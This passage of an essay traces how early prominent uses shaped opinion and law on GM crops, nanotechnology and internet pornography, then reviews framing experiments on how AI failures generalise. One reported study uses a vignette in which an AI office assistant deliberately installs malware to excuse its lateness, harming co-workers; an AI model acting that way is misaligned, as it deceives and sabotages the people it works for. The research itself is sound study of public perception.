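The category of the "genetically modified organism" came from fear of a method, before there were any products. It was a compromise that pleased neither side, and it did not look permanent. In 1993 and 1994 the Commission set out to speed up approvals. The Novel Food Regulation of 1997 let companies skip a full risk assessment for a GM food that was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which was close to the American approach. Without the events of 1996, the EU might well have continued in that direction.

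### The halt in approvals

National bans and a halt to EU approvals are the best evidence in this case that a prominent use changed policy. In early 1997 the Commission approved a GM maize against the wishes of nearly all the member states, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it. Other countries followed with their own bans. The EU approved no new GM crop after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all approvals until the law was stricter. The blockade lasted until May 2004.

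Skogstad attributes European opposition to GM food to other causes as well as the soya shipments. These included mad cow disease and the United States' dispute with the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over hormone-treated beef, which made it easy to present GM food as one more American imposition. Many Europeans also already thought that the EU made decisions in secret. The soya shipments gave campaigners a concrete example to use on each of these issues.

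The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 law but kept its definition almost word for word. It added stricter oversight, such as monitoring of crops after approval. Regulations passed in 2003 also required companies to trace GM ingredients through the food chain and to label any food in which they exceed 0.9 per cent.

The labelling and tracing rules look much more like a response to the soya than the definition does. People had objected that they could not tell what they were eating, and the new rules gave them that information. Campaigners had hoped for a ban, but Skogstad found in interviews that groups such as Greenpeace accepted labels because they expected shoppers to refuse labelled products, which would achieve nearly the same result. The biotechnology industry accepted labels so that approvals would resume. The label applies whether or not anyone has shown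 a risk, so the rule is about choice rather than safety, and whether that counts as distortion depends on what one thinks labels are for.

The EU approvals system has restricted growing GM crops more than importing them. *Consumer transparency in the production chain for plant varieties* counts 108 GM varieties approved for import as food but only one GM crop in cultivation in the EU, an insect-resistant maize grown in Spain and Portugal. Fifteen countries had banned cultivation by 2015. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), getting a GM crop approved often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in practice only large multinationals can pay. People had come to think of GM crops as something big companies make for their own benefit, and the law then made approval too expensive for almost anyone else, so a public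 laboratory with a useful disease-resistant potato would have struggled to change their minds.

### The 2018 ruling

Around 2012 biologists learned to edit genes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. It can switch off one of a plant's own genes without adding anything from another species. In the research that Regnault-Roger and colleagues review, 92 per cent of the edits are small changes of this sort, which laboratories usually cannot distinguish from natural mutations.

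The legal definition of a GM organism seemed to include gene-edited plants, but the exemption for older mutation methods suggested that they might not count. Confédération Paysanne, the farmers' union that had led the French protests against GM crops, took the French government to court over the question. On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques that had appeared or mostly been developed since 2001. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same approval as Monsanto's soya, although a plant given the same mutation by radiation did not.

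The early products influenced the ruling only indirectly. They did not determine the wording of the law, and a court asked the same question in 1995 would have had much the same text before it. But the products had made Confédération Paysanne influential on this subject, and had made it politically dangerous to reopen the definition in 2001, when legislators had the chance. After the ruling, it took another eight years to change the rule. This fits Pierson's argument about institutions, that those who have adapted to a rule will defend it.

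### The reform of 2026

In a 2021 study, the Commission concluded that the GM law was not fit for plants made with certain "new genomic techniques", the official term for gene editing and similar methods. It proposed a separate law in July 2023, which Parliament and the member states adopted on 17 June 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

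The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. Once the authorities verify that a plant qualifies, the GM rules no longer apply to it. Category 2 covers plants with more complex edits, which remain subject to an adapted form of those rules. The reform does not cover plants with genes from species they could not breed with. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them.

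According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain subject to the full GM rules. In late 2026 officials were still working out what evidence a breeder must supply to show that a plant belongs in category 1. A definition that the Commission proposed in 1988 will therefore govern gene-edited plants until 2028.

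One exclusion in the new law looks like a direct legacy of the 1990s. A plant cannot enter category 1 if its breeders edited it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. The first big GM crops, Monsanto's soya and the maize that came with it, had these traits. Parliament asked for the exclusion, and the lawmakers' stated reason is that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is true, but it is an odd reason for a rule that applies only to edited plants, since a conventional breeder can still produce a herbicide-tolerant crop without going through the GM procedure. But the harm is real, and lawmakers might have wanted to monitor it even without the history of Monsanto's crops.

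The concern about companies has also lasted. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) highlights patent safeguards meant to keep the plants affordable for farmers. Opponents still call the plants "new GMOs", as in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), and Robinson and Antoniou's *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) argues that the tests for category 1 are inadequate. The reform passed anyway, which suggests that the name frightens fewer people than it did in 1999.

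### The same crops in the United States

American farmers grew the same soya, and American food companies sold it without labels too. In the 1980s the US government had decided to regulate GM crops under existing laws, on the view that a product's characteristics mattered rather than how it was made. In practice, the method still mattered somewhat. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* records that Calgene needed permits to test and transport its tomato until 1992, when the Department of Agriculture decided that the plant was not a pest risk. Calgene voluntarily took the tomato to the Food and Drug Administration, which considered, among other things, whether its antibiotic-resistance gene was safe, and approved the tomato in May 1994. Shoppers liked it, but it cost too much to produce and distribute, and Calgene gave it up.

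The first GM foods on sale don't explain the difference between American and European responses well. Americans first encountered GM food as a tomato that promised better flavour, and most Europeans first encountered it as unlabelled soybeans. But Britain's first GM food was also a tomato, cheaper and more successful than the American one, and it did not win lasting acceptance. The tomato can't explain the US rules either, because they, like the European ones, were written before any GM product reached the shops.

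The difference in trust explains more. Seifert reports that international campaigners tried from 1999 to extend the European movement to the United States, but had far less effect there. They seemed to have a good opportunity in 2000, when StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in food. But Americans had not just been through mad cow disease, and their supermarkets were not competing to be "GM-free". Skogstad also points to differences in food culture and farm size. Any of these differences might have been enough to produce this result, and the comparison can't show which one did.

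The United States eventually made labels mandatory for GM foods in January 2022, after Americans had been eating GM soya for a quarter of a century.

### Nanotechnology tries to avoid a repeat

Nanotechnology researchers were watching the dispute over GM crops, and in the early 2000s their own field seemed to be heading for the same trouble. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), at which familiar substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm of tiny machines. Newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales, already a critic of GM crops, was worried about nanotechnology. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM seeds, demanded a moratorium on new nanomaterials. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin warned a committee of the US Congress that nanotechnology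 could lose public support as GM food had, and asked for early funding for research on risks.

Congress passed a law that year requiring the national nanotechnology research programme to study ethical and environmental questions and to seek public views, such as through citizens' panels. The National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that manufacturers list them on labels, and that the public have a say early on. A citizens' jury followed in 2005, with Greenpeace among its sponsors. These efforts applied Collingridge's point about timing by consulting people while the technology was still easy to change. The EU later required the word "nano" beside such ingredients in cosmetics, to avoid the kind of complaint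 made about unlabelled genetically modified soybeans.

Nanotechnology did not face a backlash. The panels are unlikely to be the reason, since very few people sat on one and polls throughout the 2000s showed that most of the public had heard little or nothing about it. The labels and the research on risks may have helped more, because they left campaigners less to expose.

Nanotechnology also lacked nearly everything that had made the soya famous. It reached the public in sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers and computer chips, a varied set of products that people mostly bought for their own benefit. No single company was identified with the field. Its nearest equivalent to the Pusztai affair came in 2006, when around a hundred Germans reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, and the story faded, whereas Pusztai's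 claim had remained influential in the press even after other scientists disputed it. Public distrust was already high when Pusztai made his claim, but not when the Magic Nano story broke. It is hard to show that public dialogue made the difference, because there doesn't seem to be a country that invested heavily in nanotechnology, skipped the dialogue and had a backlash.

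## Internet pornography and the US Communications Decency Act

The Communications Decency Act was the first American law on what people could post on the internet. Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced it in February 1995, and President Clinton signed it a year later. A judge blocked part of it within a week, and the Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecent material in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

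Most Americans had not yet used the internet in 1995, but they had heard politicians praise it. Vice President Al Gore wanted a network that linked every school and library, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, talked of a national town meeting by computer. People had therefore heard about other uses of the internet before that summer, when pornography was probably the most prominent one for a few weeks.

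### *Time*'s cover story

In late June 1995 *Time* magazine published a cover story on "cyberporn", in an issue dated 3 July. Its writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, had offered the editors an exclusive on a Carnegie Mellon University study, an undergraduate research paper by Marty Rimm that the *Georgetown Law Journal* was about to publish. Students edit most American law journals, so an article can appear in one without any specialist having checked its statistics. According to an account kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, scholarly journals had already turned Rimm down. The story soon reached all three network newscasts and the front pages of 136 large newspapers.

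The number that people remembered was 83.5 per cent. It came from Usenet, a collection of thousands of public discussion groups, and only from the groups where people stored picture files. In those groups, 83.5 per cent of the pictures were pornographic. Elmer-DeWitt's article, which the Congressional Record reprinted under the heading *Cyberporn* (1995), also gave two figures that put this in proportion. Pornographic pictures made up about 3 per cent of all Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Multiplying them gives

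$$0.03 \times 0.115 \approx 0.0035,$$

or about a third of one per cent. This is only a rough guide, because one figure counts messages and the other measures traffic, and a picture takes up far more space than a few lines of text. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, gives Rimm's own estimate as 2.5 per cent, which is still nothing like 83.5. Of the 11,576 web sites in the study, nine had pornographic material.

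Rimm surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, stories, descriptions and film clips for the study. Most came from "adult" bulletin boards, private computers that customers dialled directly and that were not part of the internet. Their operators charged fees and asked for proof of age. Mike Godwin, the EFF's lawyer, pointed out that most of the data came from 68 such boards, although Rimm presented the work as a study of the whole "information superhighway". Godwin compared this to judging all of print from the adult bookshops of Times Square.

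Godwin and Donna Hoffman, an academic who studied online markets, had both warned *Time* before publication, according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*. Afterwards, Hoffman and Novak (1995) criticized the paper at length in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*, and users of an online forum began investigating Rimm's past. They found that he had also written a manual called *The Pornographer's Handbook*, and they found his school-newspaper survey on teenage gambling. Casino operators had called the survey flawed, and New Jersey had raised its gambling age to 21 after it.

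*Time* ran a follow-up on the dispute over its cover story within three weeks. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), Elmer-DeWitt calls the cover story the worst of his 35-year career and admits that he sensed the problem with the study while writing but was too ambitious to raise it.

### The vote before the cover

On 26 June Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that 900,000 images had been surveyed and that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic". He had combined figures from two different sources. The 917,410 items were all sexually explicit because Rimm had sought out such material, so 83.5 percent could not be the share of them that was pornographic. ClariNews (1995) reports that Hoffman blamed *Time*'s cover for the mistake.

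Grassley's serious misreading did not produce the Communications Decency Act. The Senate had already passed that measure, sponsored by Exon, by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June, twelve days before Grassley spoke. Grassley was promoting a separate bill, and ProPublica's record of it lists no action after a committee hearing on 24 July. Rimm was to have been the star witness at that hearing but did not appear.

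A different exhibit had worked on the senators. A few weeks earlier Exon's bill had looked dead, and the chairman of the committee responsible meant to set it aside. Exon then had a friend download some of the rawer pictures available online, put the printouts in a blue folder, and invited colleagues to come and look at them on the Senate floor. Television carried the debate live, and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could later call pro-pornography. "The pornographers may become the primary beneficiary of the information revolution," Exon warned, as quoted by Thaler (1995), in *From the Senate floor*. (Elmer-DeWitt's 2015 article has Exon looking through a folder of Rimm's findings. The same writer's 1995 article, published within two weeks of the vote, says the pictures came from the friend, and is more likely to be right.)

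The blue folder served as a typical example of the whole internet, and the senators had little other information to compare it with. Nobody had held a hearing on the provisions, and the Senate rejected a proposal from Patrick Leahy of Vermont to study the internet before legislating. Leahy later complained that the Senate "went in willy-nilly" after an hour or so of discussion.

*Time*'s cover could still have helped the measure through its remaining stages. Gingrich had denounced the measure as a violation of free speech, and its prospects in the House looked poor. House and Senate negotiators nevertheless kept the ban on indecent material and rejected amendments that would have narrowed it. By then critics had discredited Rimm's paper, so if the cover helped, it did so by keeping the subject in the news. It had not won over the public. In a poll for *Time* and CNN that June, 42 per cent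 of Americans favoured broadcasting-style controls on sexual content online and 48 per cent opposed them.

### What the Act banned

Exon planned to extend the existing rules for an older technology, "dial-a-porn", recorded sexual messages that people paid to hear by telephone. This was an unpromising model because the Supreme Court had struck down a ban on indecent dial-a-porn in 1989, allowing Congress to forbid only messages that were legally obscene. Under American law, obscenity is a narrow category without constitutional protection, but adults have a right to indecent speech, which is a wider category.

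The Act made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material online where a minor could see it. Each offence carried up to two years in prison. Defendants could escape conviction by showing that they had taken effective steps to keep minors out, or had required a credit card or adult identification number.

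In October 1995, a senator who had backed Leahy's alternative objected that the Constitution protects indecent speech and that a complete ban was not the least restrictive way to protect children (Congressional Record, 1995). The Supreme Court gave much the same reasons twenty months later.

### *Reno v. ACLU*

The American Civil Liberties Union and 19 other plaintiffs sued as soon as Clinton signed the Act. Another 27 sued later, among them Microsoft, America Online and the American Library Association. The three judges who heard the case investigated what Congress had not, and made 410 findings of fact. Both sides had agreed on 356 of these in advance.

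The Supreme Court used those findings to describe an internet very different from the one in the blue folder. About 40 million people used it, and they could find discussion groups on the music of Wagner, Balkan politics, AIDS prevention and the Chicago Bulls. The justices compared the Web to a vast library and a sprawling mall, and said that anyone with a phone line could become "a town crier". Sexual material was widely available, but users seldom came across it by accident, because reaching it took a series of deliberate steps and nearly all such images came with warnings.

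This description affected which constitutional test the Court applied. The government wanted the Court to treat the internet somewhat like radio, where officials may penalise indecent language. The justices replied that radio frequencies were scarce, the government had long regulated radio, and broadcasts entered homes uninvited. They found that none of this was true of the internet, so they held the Act to the strictest test.

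The law failed in court for several reasons. Congress had not defined "indecent", the term in one provision, and had used "patently offensive" in the other, so people could not know whether a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was a crime. Speakers also could not reliably tell who was under 18 in e-mail, newsgroups or chat rooms. If one member of a 100-person chat group was a minor, the other 99 would have to talk as though to a child. The government answered that the law applied only when the sender knew a minor was present, but the Court said this would let anyone who disliked a conversation silence it by logging on and announcing that a 17-year-old was there. Finally, the government had not shown why a milder measure, such as filtering software for parents, would not work as well.

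The Act was poorly suited to the commercial pornography Exon had warned about, and even less suited to other material online. Commercial pornographers could protect themselves by asking for a credit card, as some already did, but most charities and amateur publishers could not afford to. A parent who e-mailed birth control advice to a 17-year-old at college could have gone to prison, and a museum that posted nude photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe had reason to fear prosecution. The Justice Department had also told Congress that existing laws let it prosecute obscenity, child pornography and the solicitation of children.

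Seven justices joined the main opinion. Sandra Day O'Connor and William Rehnquist agreed with most of the result, but would have kept the ban for messages that the sender knew would reach only minors. O'Connor saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones" online, as states had long done with bars and cinemas. O'Connor wrote that such zones were lawful in principle, but that the technology for checking ages was not yet available across the internet "as it exists in 1997".

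### The clause that survived

Two members of the House, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had offered another answer to the same worry. They were concerned about a May 1995 New York court ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran online bulletin boards, including one on finance, and tried to keep them civil. A brokerage sued over a user's post, and the court held that because Prodigy policed its boards, it was responsible for what appeared on them, as a newspaper is. In 1991 another court had declined to hold a rival, CompuServe, responsible for content on its boards, which it did not police. A company that removed pornography or abuse therefore took on a legal risk that a company with no rules avoided.

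Their amendment, now known as Section 230, reversed this. A service is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post, and removing material it finds objectionable does not make it liable. Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History* reproduces the negotiators' report, which lists the Prodigy ruling as one the section was meant to overrule.

Cox and Wyden intended Section 230 as a substitute for Exon's ban, but Congress enacted both. Techdirt's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) quotes Cox describing it as a reproach to Exon. Critics of Section 230 dispute this reading. Graw Leary (2024), in testimony to Congress, stressed that the whole Act grew out of a wish to protect children, and that even opponents of Exon's approach shared that aim. Both accounts can be true, because the section's official title was "Online Family Empowerment" and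 its sponsors argued that parents with good software would protect children better than federal prosecutors.

The difference in scope between Section 230 and Exon's ban explains why only Section 230 lasted better than haste does, since Congress held no hearings on either. Exon's ban made sense only if indecency was the main thing to know about the internet. Section 230 settled who was legally responsible for a user's words on any subject, a question that came up on every site that let strangers post. It also restricted lawsuits rather than speech, so it faced nothing like the same constitutional objection.

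Section 230 had enormous effects. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cox called it the foundation of sites such as Yelp, eBay, Facebook and Wikipedia. Cox is not a neutral judge, but running a site that publishes millions of strangers' posts would certainly be riskier without the law. Companies then came to depend on the rule and had strong reasons to defend it, much as Pierson's account of institutions would predict. Cox also thinks some courts have stretched the protection too far, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*.

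Congress also drafted Section 230 with early examples in mind, Prodigy and CompuServe. Their bulletin boards mostly displayed what users typed, so the drafters did not have to consider services that choose which posts to show each reader. Much of the later argument over the section concerns such services. If early examples distorted internet law in a lasting way, Prodigy and CompuServe are more likely to have done so than the pornography.

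### Age checks in 2025

Congress tried again with a narrower law aimed at commercial sites, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it too was probably unconstitutional. But on 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld by six votes to three a Texas law that makes some sites check their visitors' ages. Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains that the law covers commercial sites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

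Texas's better drafting is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the whole one. The Texas law leaves out e-mail, private chat and charities, and it uses the "harmful to minors" standard that the negotiators rejected in 1996. But the federal law that the Court considered in 2004 was also confined to commercial sites and used a similar standard.

The facts had changed as well. O'Connor had tied the 1997 result to the technology of the day, and age checks have since become much more practical. Children now have the internet on their phones. The finding that users seldom come across sexual material by accident was about a Web of typed addresses and warning pages that few of these children would recognise. The Court's hopeful view of the internet was also formed early, and it guided the law for 28 years.

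Yet the justices also used a less demanding test than in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Texas law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the stricter test should have applied. If new facts alone had been enough, Texas could have won under that test, so part of the change comes from how the justices weigh an adult's inconvenience against a child's exposure.

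The 1995 idea that the internet is mostly pornography, as Grassley had described it, does not seem to have come back with the ruling. The Texas law treats pornography as confined to identifiable sites and leaves the rest alone. The worry about children did persist, but it is far older than the internet and did not depend on Rimm's paper or Exon's folder. The law may now cover too little, because it does not apply to a social network on which a tenth of the posts are pornographic, however many children use it.

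## Experiments on how one use colours judgement of a whole technology

British shoppers first encountered Monsanto's soya in 1996, the year of the mad cow crisis, and Americans turned against nuclear power while they were losing faith in government generally. Nobody can rerun those years with one factor removed. Experimenters can do something similar on a small scale by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the same technology and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from what they read. If the accounts stressed different considerations, researchers call that difference a framing effect.

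To fully test whether the first prominent use of a technology shapes opinion of the whole, researchers would have to vary which use people heard about first, ask for opinions on the whole technology and not just that use, and question the same people again some weeks later. Most experiments do only one or two of these.

### Carbon nanotubes in 2008

First impressions of a technology are easiest to study when people know nothing about it, and in 2008 nanotechnology was still unfamiliar enough for this. That year the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen asked 621 voters what they thought of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms with possible uses in energy and electronics. The voters were divided into nine groups, which differed in the arguments and facts they were given before the question.

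An argument about health risks that cited no facts lowered support for nanotubes by 18.8 per cent, and a factual finding about health lowered it by 15.5 per cent. With about 70 voters per condition, the difference is too small to mean much, so evidence seems to have worked about as well as bare assertion. One would expect this of a frame, since voters who had never thought about nanotubes needed only to learn that health was what to worry about.

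Druckman and Bolsen went back to their voters ten days later with new studies. People thought the studies that agreed with the opinions they had already formed were stronger, and they tended to count neutral studies as support. Pierson describes the same filtering in politics.

The follow-up came only ten days later, though. It shows that opinions affect how people read, but not that the frame produced those opinions. Someone who disliked nanotubes on the tenth day may have been suspicious of new technology all along, and Druckman and Bolsen found that facts influenced opinion no more than background factors such as a person's values.

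### When a second message arrives

Policy debates go on for months or years, but most framing research covers a single point in time, as Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out. One exception is a 2010 study in which Dennis Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages on political issues such as the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Some people got both sides at once, and others got them days or weeks apart.

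Opposing messages roughly cancelled out when people heard them together. When people heard them some time apart, most favoured the later message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought hard about each message as it came in kept their first opinion and gave the later message less weight.

A little arithmetic shows what has to happen for the earlier message to win. Suppose that a negative message and a later positive one are equally strong. A fraction *r* of the negative message's effect survives until the positive one arrives, and the reader accepts a fraction *s* of the positive one. The net change in opinion, in units of one message's full strength, is

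$$s - r,$$

so the early message wins only if *r* is larger than *s*. Someone who has mostly forgotten it (*r* = 0.3) and has no reason to resist the new one (*s* = 1) ends up 0.7 in favour. Someone who remembers nearly all of it (*r* = 0.9) and discounts what comes later (*s* = 0.5) ends up 0.4 against. These numbers are invented, but Chong and Druckman's two kinds of people differ in roughly this way.

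If most people go with the latest message, the first use of a technology has no special influence on them, and their idea of it should change whenever the news does. That is a serious problem for the simplest form of the claim that first uses shape public understanding. American opinion on nuclear power more or less followed the publicity of the 1950s and then the very different publicity of the 1970s.

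Part of the claim still holds, for two reasons. Newspapers and campaigners retell a famous case for years, so it can be both the first and the most recent thing people have heard. Its influence then comes from its fame, and coming first may have helped only by making it famous. People outside a laboratory also choose what to read. Chong and Druckman gave everyone in the relevant groups the second message, but a person who already distrusts GM food may never read an article in its favour.

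In their later paper *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman report that people who are motivated to form strong opinions from an initial frame tend to defend them when they hear the other side. Campaigners, specialist journalists and legislative committee staff probably belong to this group more often than the average voter does. Since these people also shape the policy image and draft the rules, an early example might influence a ministry for longer than it influences the public. However, this is a guess about who belongs to the group, and the experiments did not use legislators.

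### From one government algorithm to another

The nanotube and Patriot Act experiments tested how long an impression lasts. Other researchers have studied how far one spreads, and AI seems unusual in this respect.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents would receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung adapted a news report of this case for an experiment. Half the participants read that an algorithm had cut the hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong.

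The researchers did the same with other failures in public services. The figures below are average ratings of how likely people thought another failure was, with higher numbers meaning more likely.

| Failure that people read about | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to home care in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong benefit payments in Britain | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
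| False accusations of fraud in Michigan | 202 people who trained or worked in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Miscalculated unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The gap is modest and runs in the same direction every time. In the Arkansas case it is 0.36 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

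Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 people and call the effect "algorithmic transference". They explain it with an old finding about prejudice, that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. When they asked 300 people how far various agents belonged to their own group, human employees scored 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. In the study of Michigan's unemployment benefits, people also rated algorithms as more alike (5.60) than employees (4.46). This perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between algorithms and people.

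None of the four experiments in the table included a group that read about no failure, so participants might already have thought algorithms were bad at this kind of work, regardless of the news story. The researchers partly addressed this by telling everyone in the unemployment study that between 35 and 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong on average. A further experiment with 403 people is more convincing. Some of them also read that the failing agent came from a varied group whose members had little in common, and this eliminated the difference between algorithms and people. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused that difference, one sentence about variety should not have removed it.

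In the unemployment study, participants who scored high on a 16-question multiple-choice test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low. The technology workers in the table showed about the same gap as everyone else. Officials with technical training are therefore probably not immune to the influence of a vivid failure.

Participants judged a second algorithm that did much the same job in another state, so the result doesn't establish that a benefits scandal changes what people think of AI in medicine or in cars. Some generalising from one algorithm to another is also reasonable. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or buy from different suppliers. That was a fair description of benefits software around 2020, but it is less true of products built on the same general-purpose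 AI model, which can do many different tasks. If two states bought chatbots that ran on the same model, a failure in one would be good evidence about the other.

### A chatbot that sabotages its office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked whether one agent's wrongdoing affects people's judgement of others in the same way as incompetence does. Participants read about an office assistant on the day of an important deadline. Some were told the assistant was a chatbot, others that it was human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its falling behind. Its co-workers can't do their jobs, and many are scolded for poor performance. In the other version the assistant downloads ordinary software, with little effect.

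Participants then rated how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were each to behave well or badly in various situations, such as saving someone at some risk to themselves or breaking the law against instructions. They also rated how much moral concern each deserved.

In the first experiment, with 720 people, a bad assistant lowered opinions of its whole group. The effect was just as large for human assistants as for chatbots.

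The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and replaced the narrow groups with "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The assistant, now described as an AI rather than a chatbot, still lowered opinions of all AIs. When the assistant was human, people thought less of the assistant but not of humanity. They judged the individual AI less harshly than the human who did the same thing, even though the AI's behaviour lowered their opinion of AIs in general.

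One bad human assistant was unlikely to change people's view of humans in general, because people know thousands of humans. Most know only a few AI systems, and, as with the first draws from Pierson's urn, a new example counts for more when there are few others. The double standard may therefore come from people's limited experience with AI, in which case it should shrink as they use more kinds of it. Manoli and colleagues prefer Longoni and colleagues' explanation, that AIs look alike to outsiders, but the Manoli experiments can't separate the two. The researchers also changed several things at once between the experiments, including the name, the breadth of the group and having everyone in the second experiment rate both AIs and humans, so it is unclear which change made the human spillover disappear.

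The story is also rather unlike any failure that people had met in real products. Its chatbot plots to avoid work, which implies that it has motives, and readers who accept that may already be thinking of the machines in films.

### Mistakes that no person would make

The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied how people predict an AI's performance from a few examples of its work, and found that they rely on what would be hard or easy for a human. People read too much into an AI's failure at a task that humans find easy, and take it as strong evidence that the system is bad in general. They also expect too much from an AI that has succeeded at something humans find difficult.

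With people, this is a sensible way to think. Suppose that one competent accountant in a hundred would fail a simple sum, against thirty incompetent ones in a hundred. A failure is then thirty times likelier from an incompetent accountant. If someone had no idea beforehand which kind they were dealing with, the odds go from even to

$$\frac{30}{30+1} \approx 97\%$$

that the accountant is incompetent. AI systems find different things difficult. Suppose that 20 per cent of generally good systems fail the same simple sum, and 30 per cent of bad ones. The failure is now only one and a half times likelier from a bad system, and the probability that the system is bad rises to just 60 per cent. (All these percentages are made up.) Someone who reasons about the AI as if it were an accountant will be far too sure.

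Dreyfuss and Raux found this in laboratory experiments and in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of the AI's answers were less like what a person would have said, but no more informative about how good the system was. Potential users still trusted and engaged with it less after seeing them.

This suggests which early uses are likely to mislead. People will expect too little of a system after a blunder that looks stupid to humans, and too much after a success at something humans respect. These errors need not cancel out, since the public may hear much more about one than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were judging a particular system, though, so their results concern how people generalise from one task to another within it. Longoni and colleagues studied the further step of generalising from one system to AI as a whole.

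### Election deception and support for a halt

So far the experiments have been about trust and blame. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke also asked about rules in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), so their study comes closest to testing the claim that a prominent use changes what people want governments to do.

The research began with a survey of 1,199 Americans in April 2024. Each person read short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI, drawn from a list of fifteen, and said how much each use worried them and whether it broke campaign norms. The shares below are the percentages of respondents who answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

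| Use of AI by a campaign | Worried | Saw a broken norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Automated interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Optimising advertisements | 64% | 58% |
| Harmless deepfakes | 56% | 57% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

Respondents judged the same technique differently depending on its use. When campaigns used deepfakes to attack, 72 per cent were worried, compared with 56 per cent when the purpose was harmless. This is evidence against the idea that a notorious fake teaches the public to condemn all synthetic video. But half worried about AI even when a campaign used it only to allocate its budget, so there was also considerable unease about AI in general.

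In June 2024 the researchers ran an experiment with 1,985 other Americans. One group read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, a second about its use in a campaign's internal operations, and a third about its use in reaching voters. A control group read nothing. All four groups then said whether they agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and be temporarily banned.

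In the control group 29 per cent agreed. Among those who had read about deception, 38 per cent did. With 497 people in each group, chance alone could easily move the gap a few points, and a rough calculation of the 95 per cent margin gives

$$0.09 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{497}+\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{497}} \approx 0.09 \pm 0.06,$$

or somewhere between 3 and 15 points. Even the lower figure would be a lot for a short text. The people who read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives, and were readier to put safety ahead of innovation.

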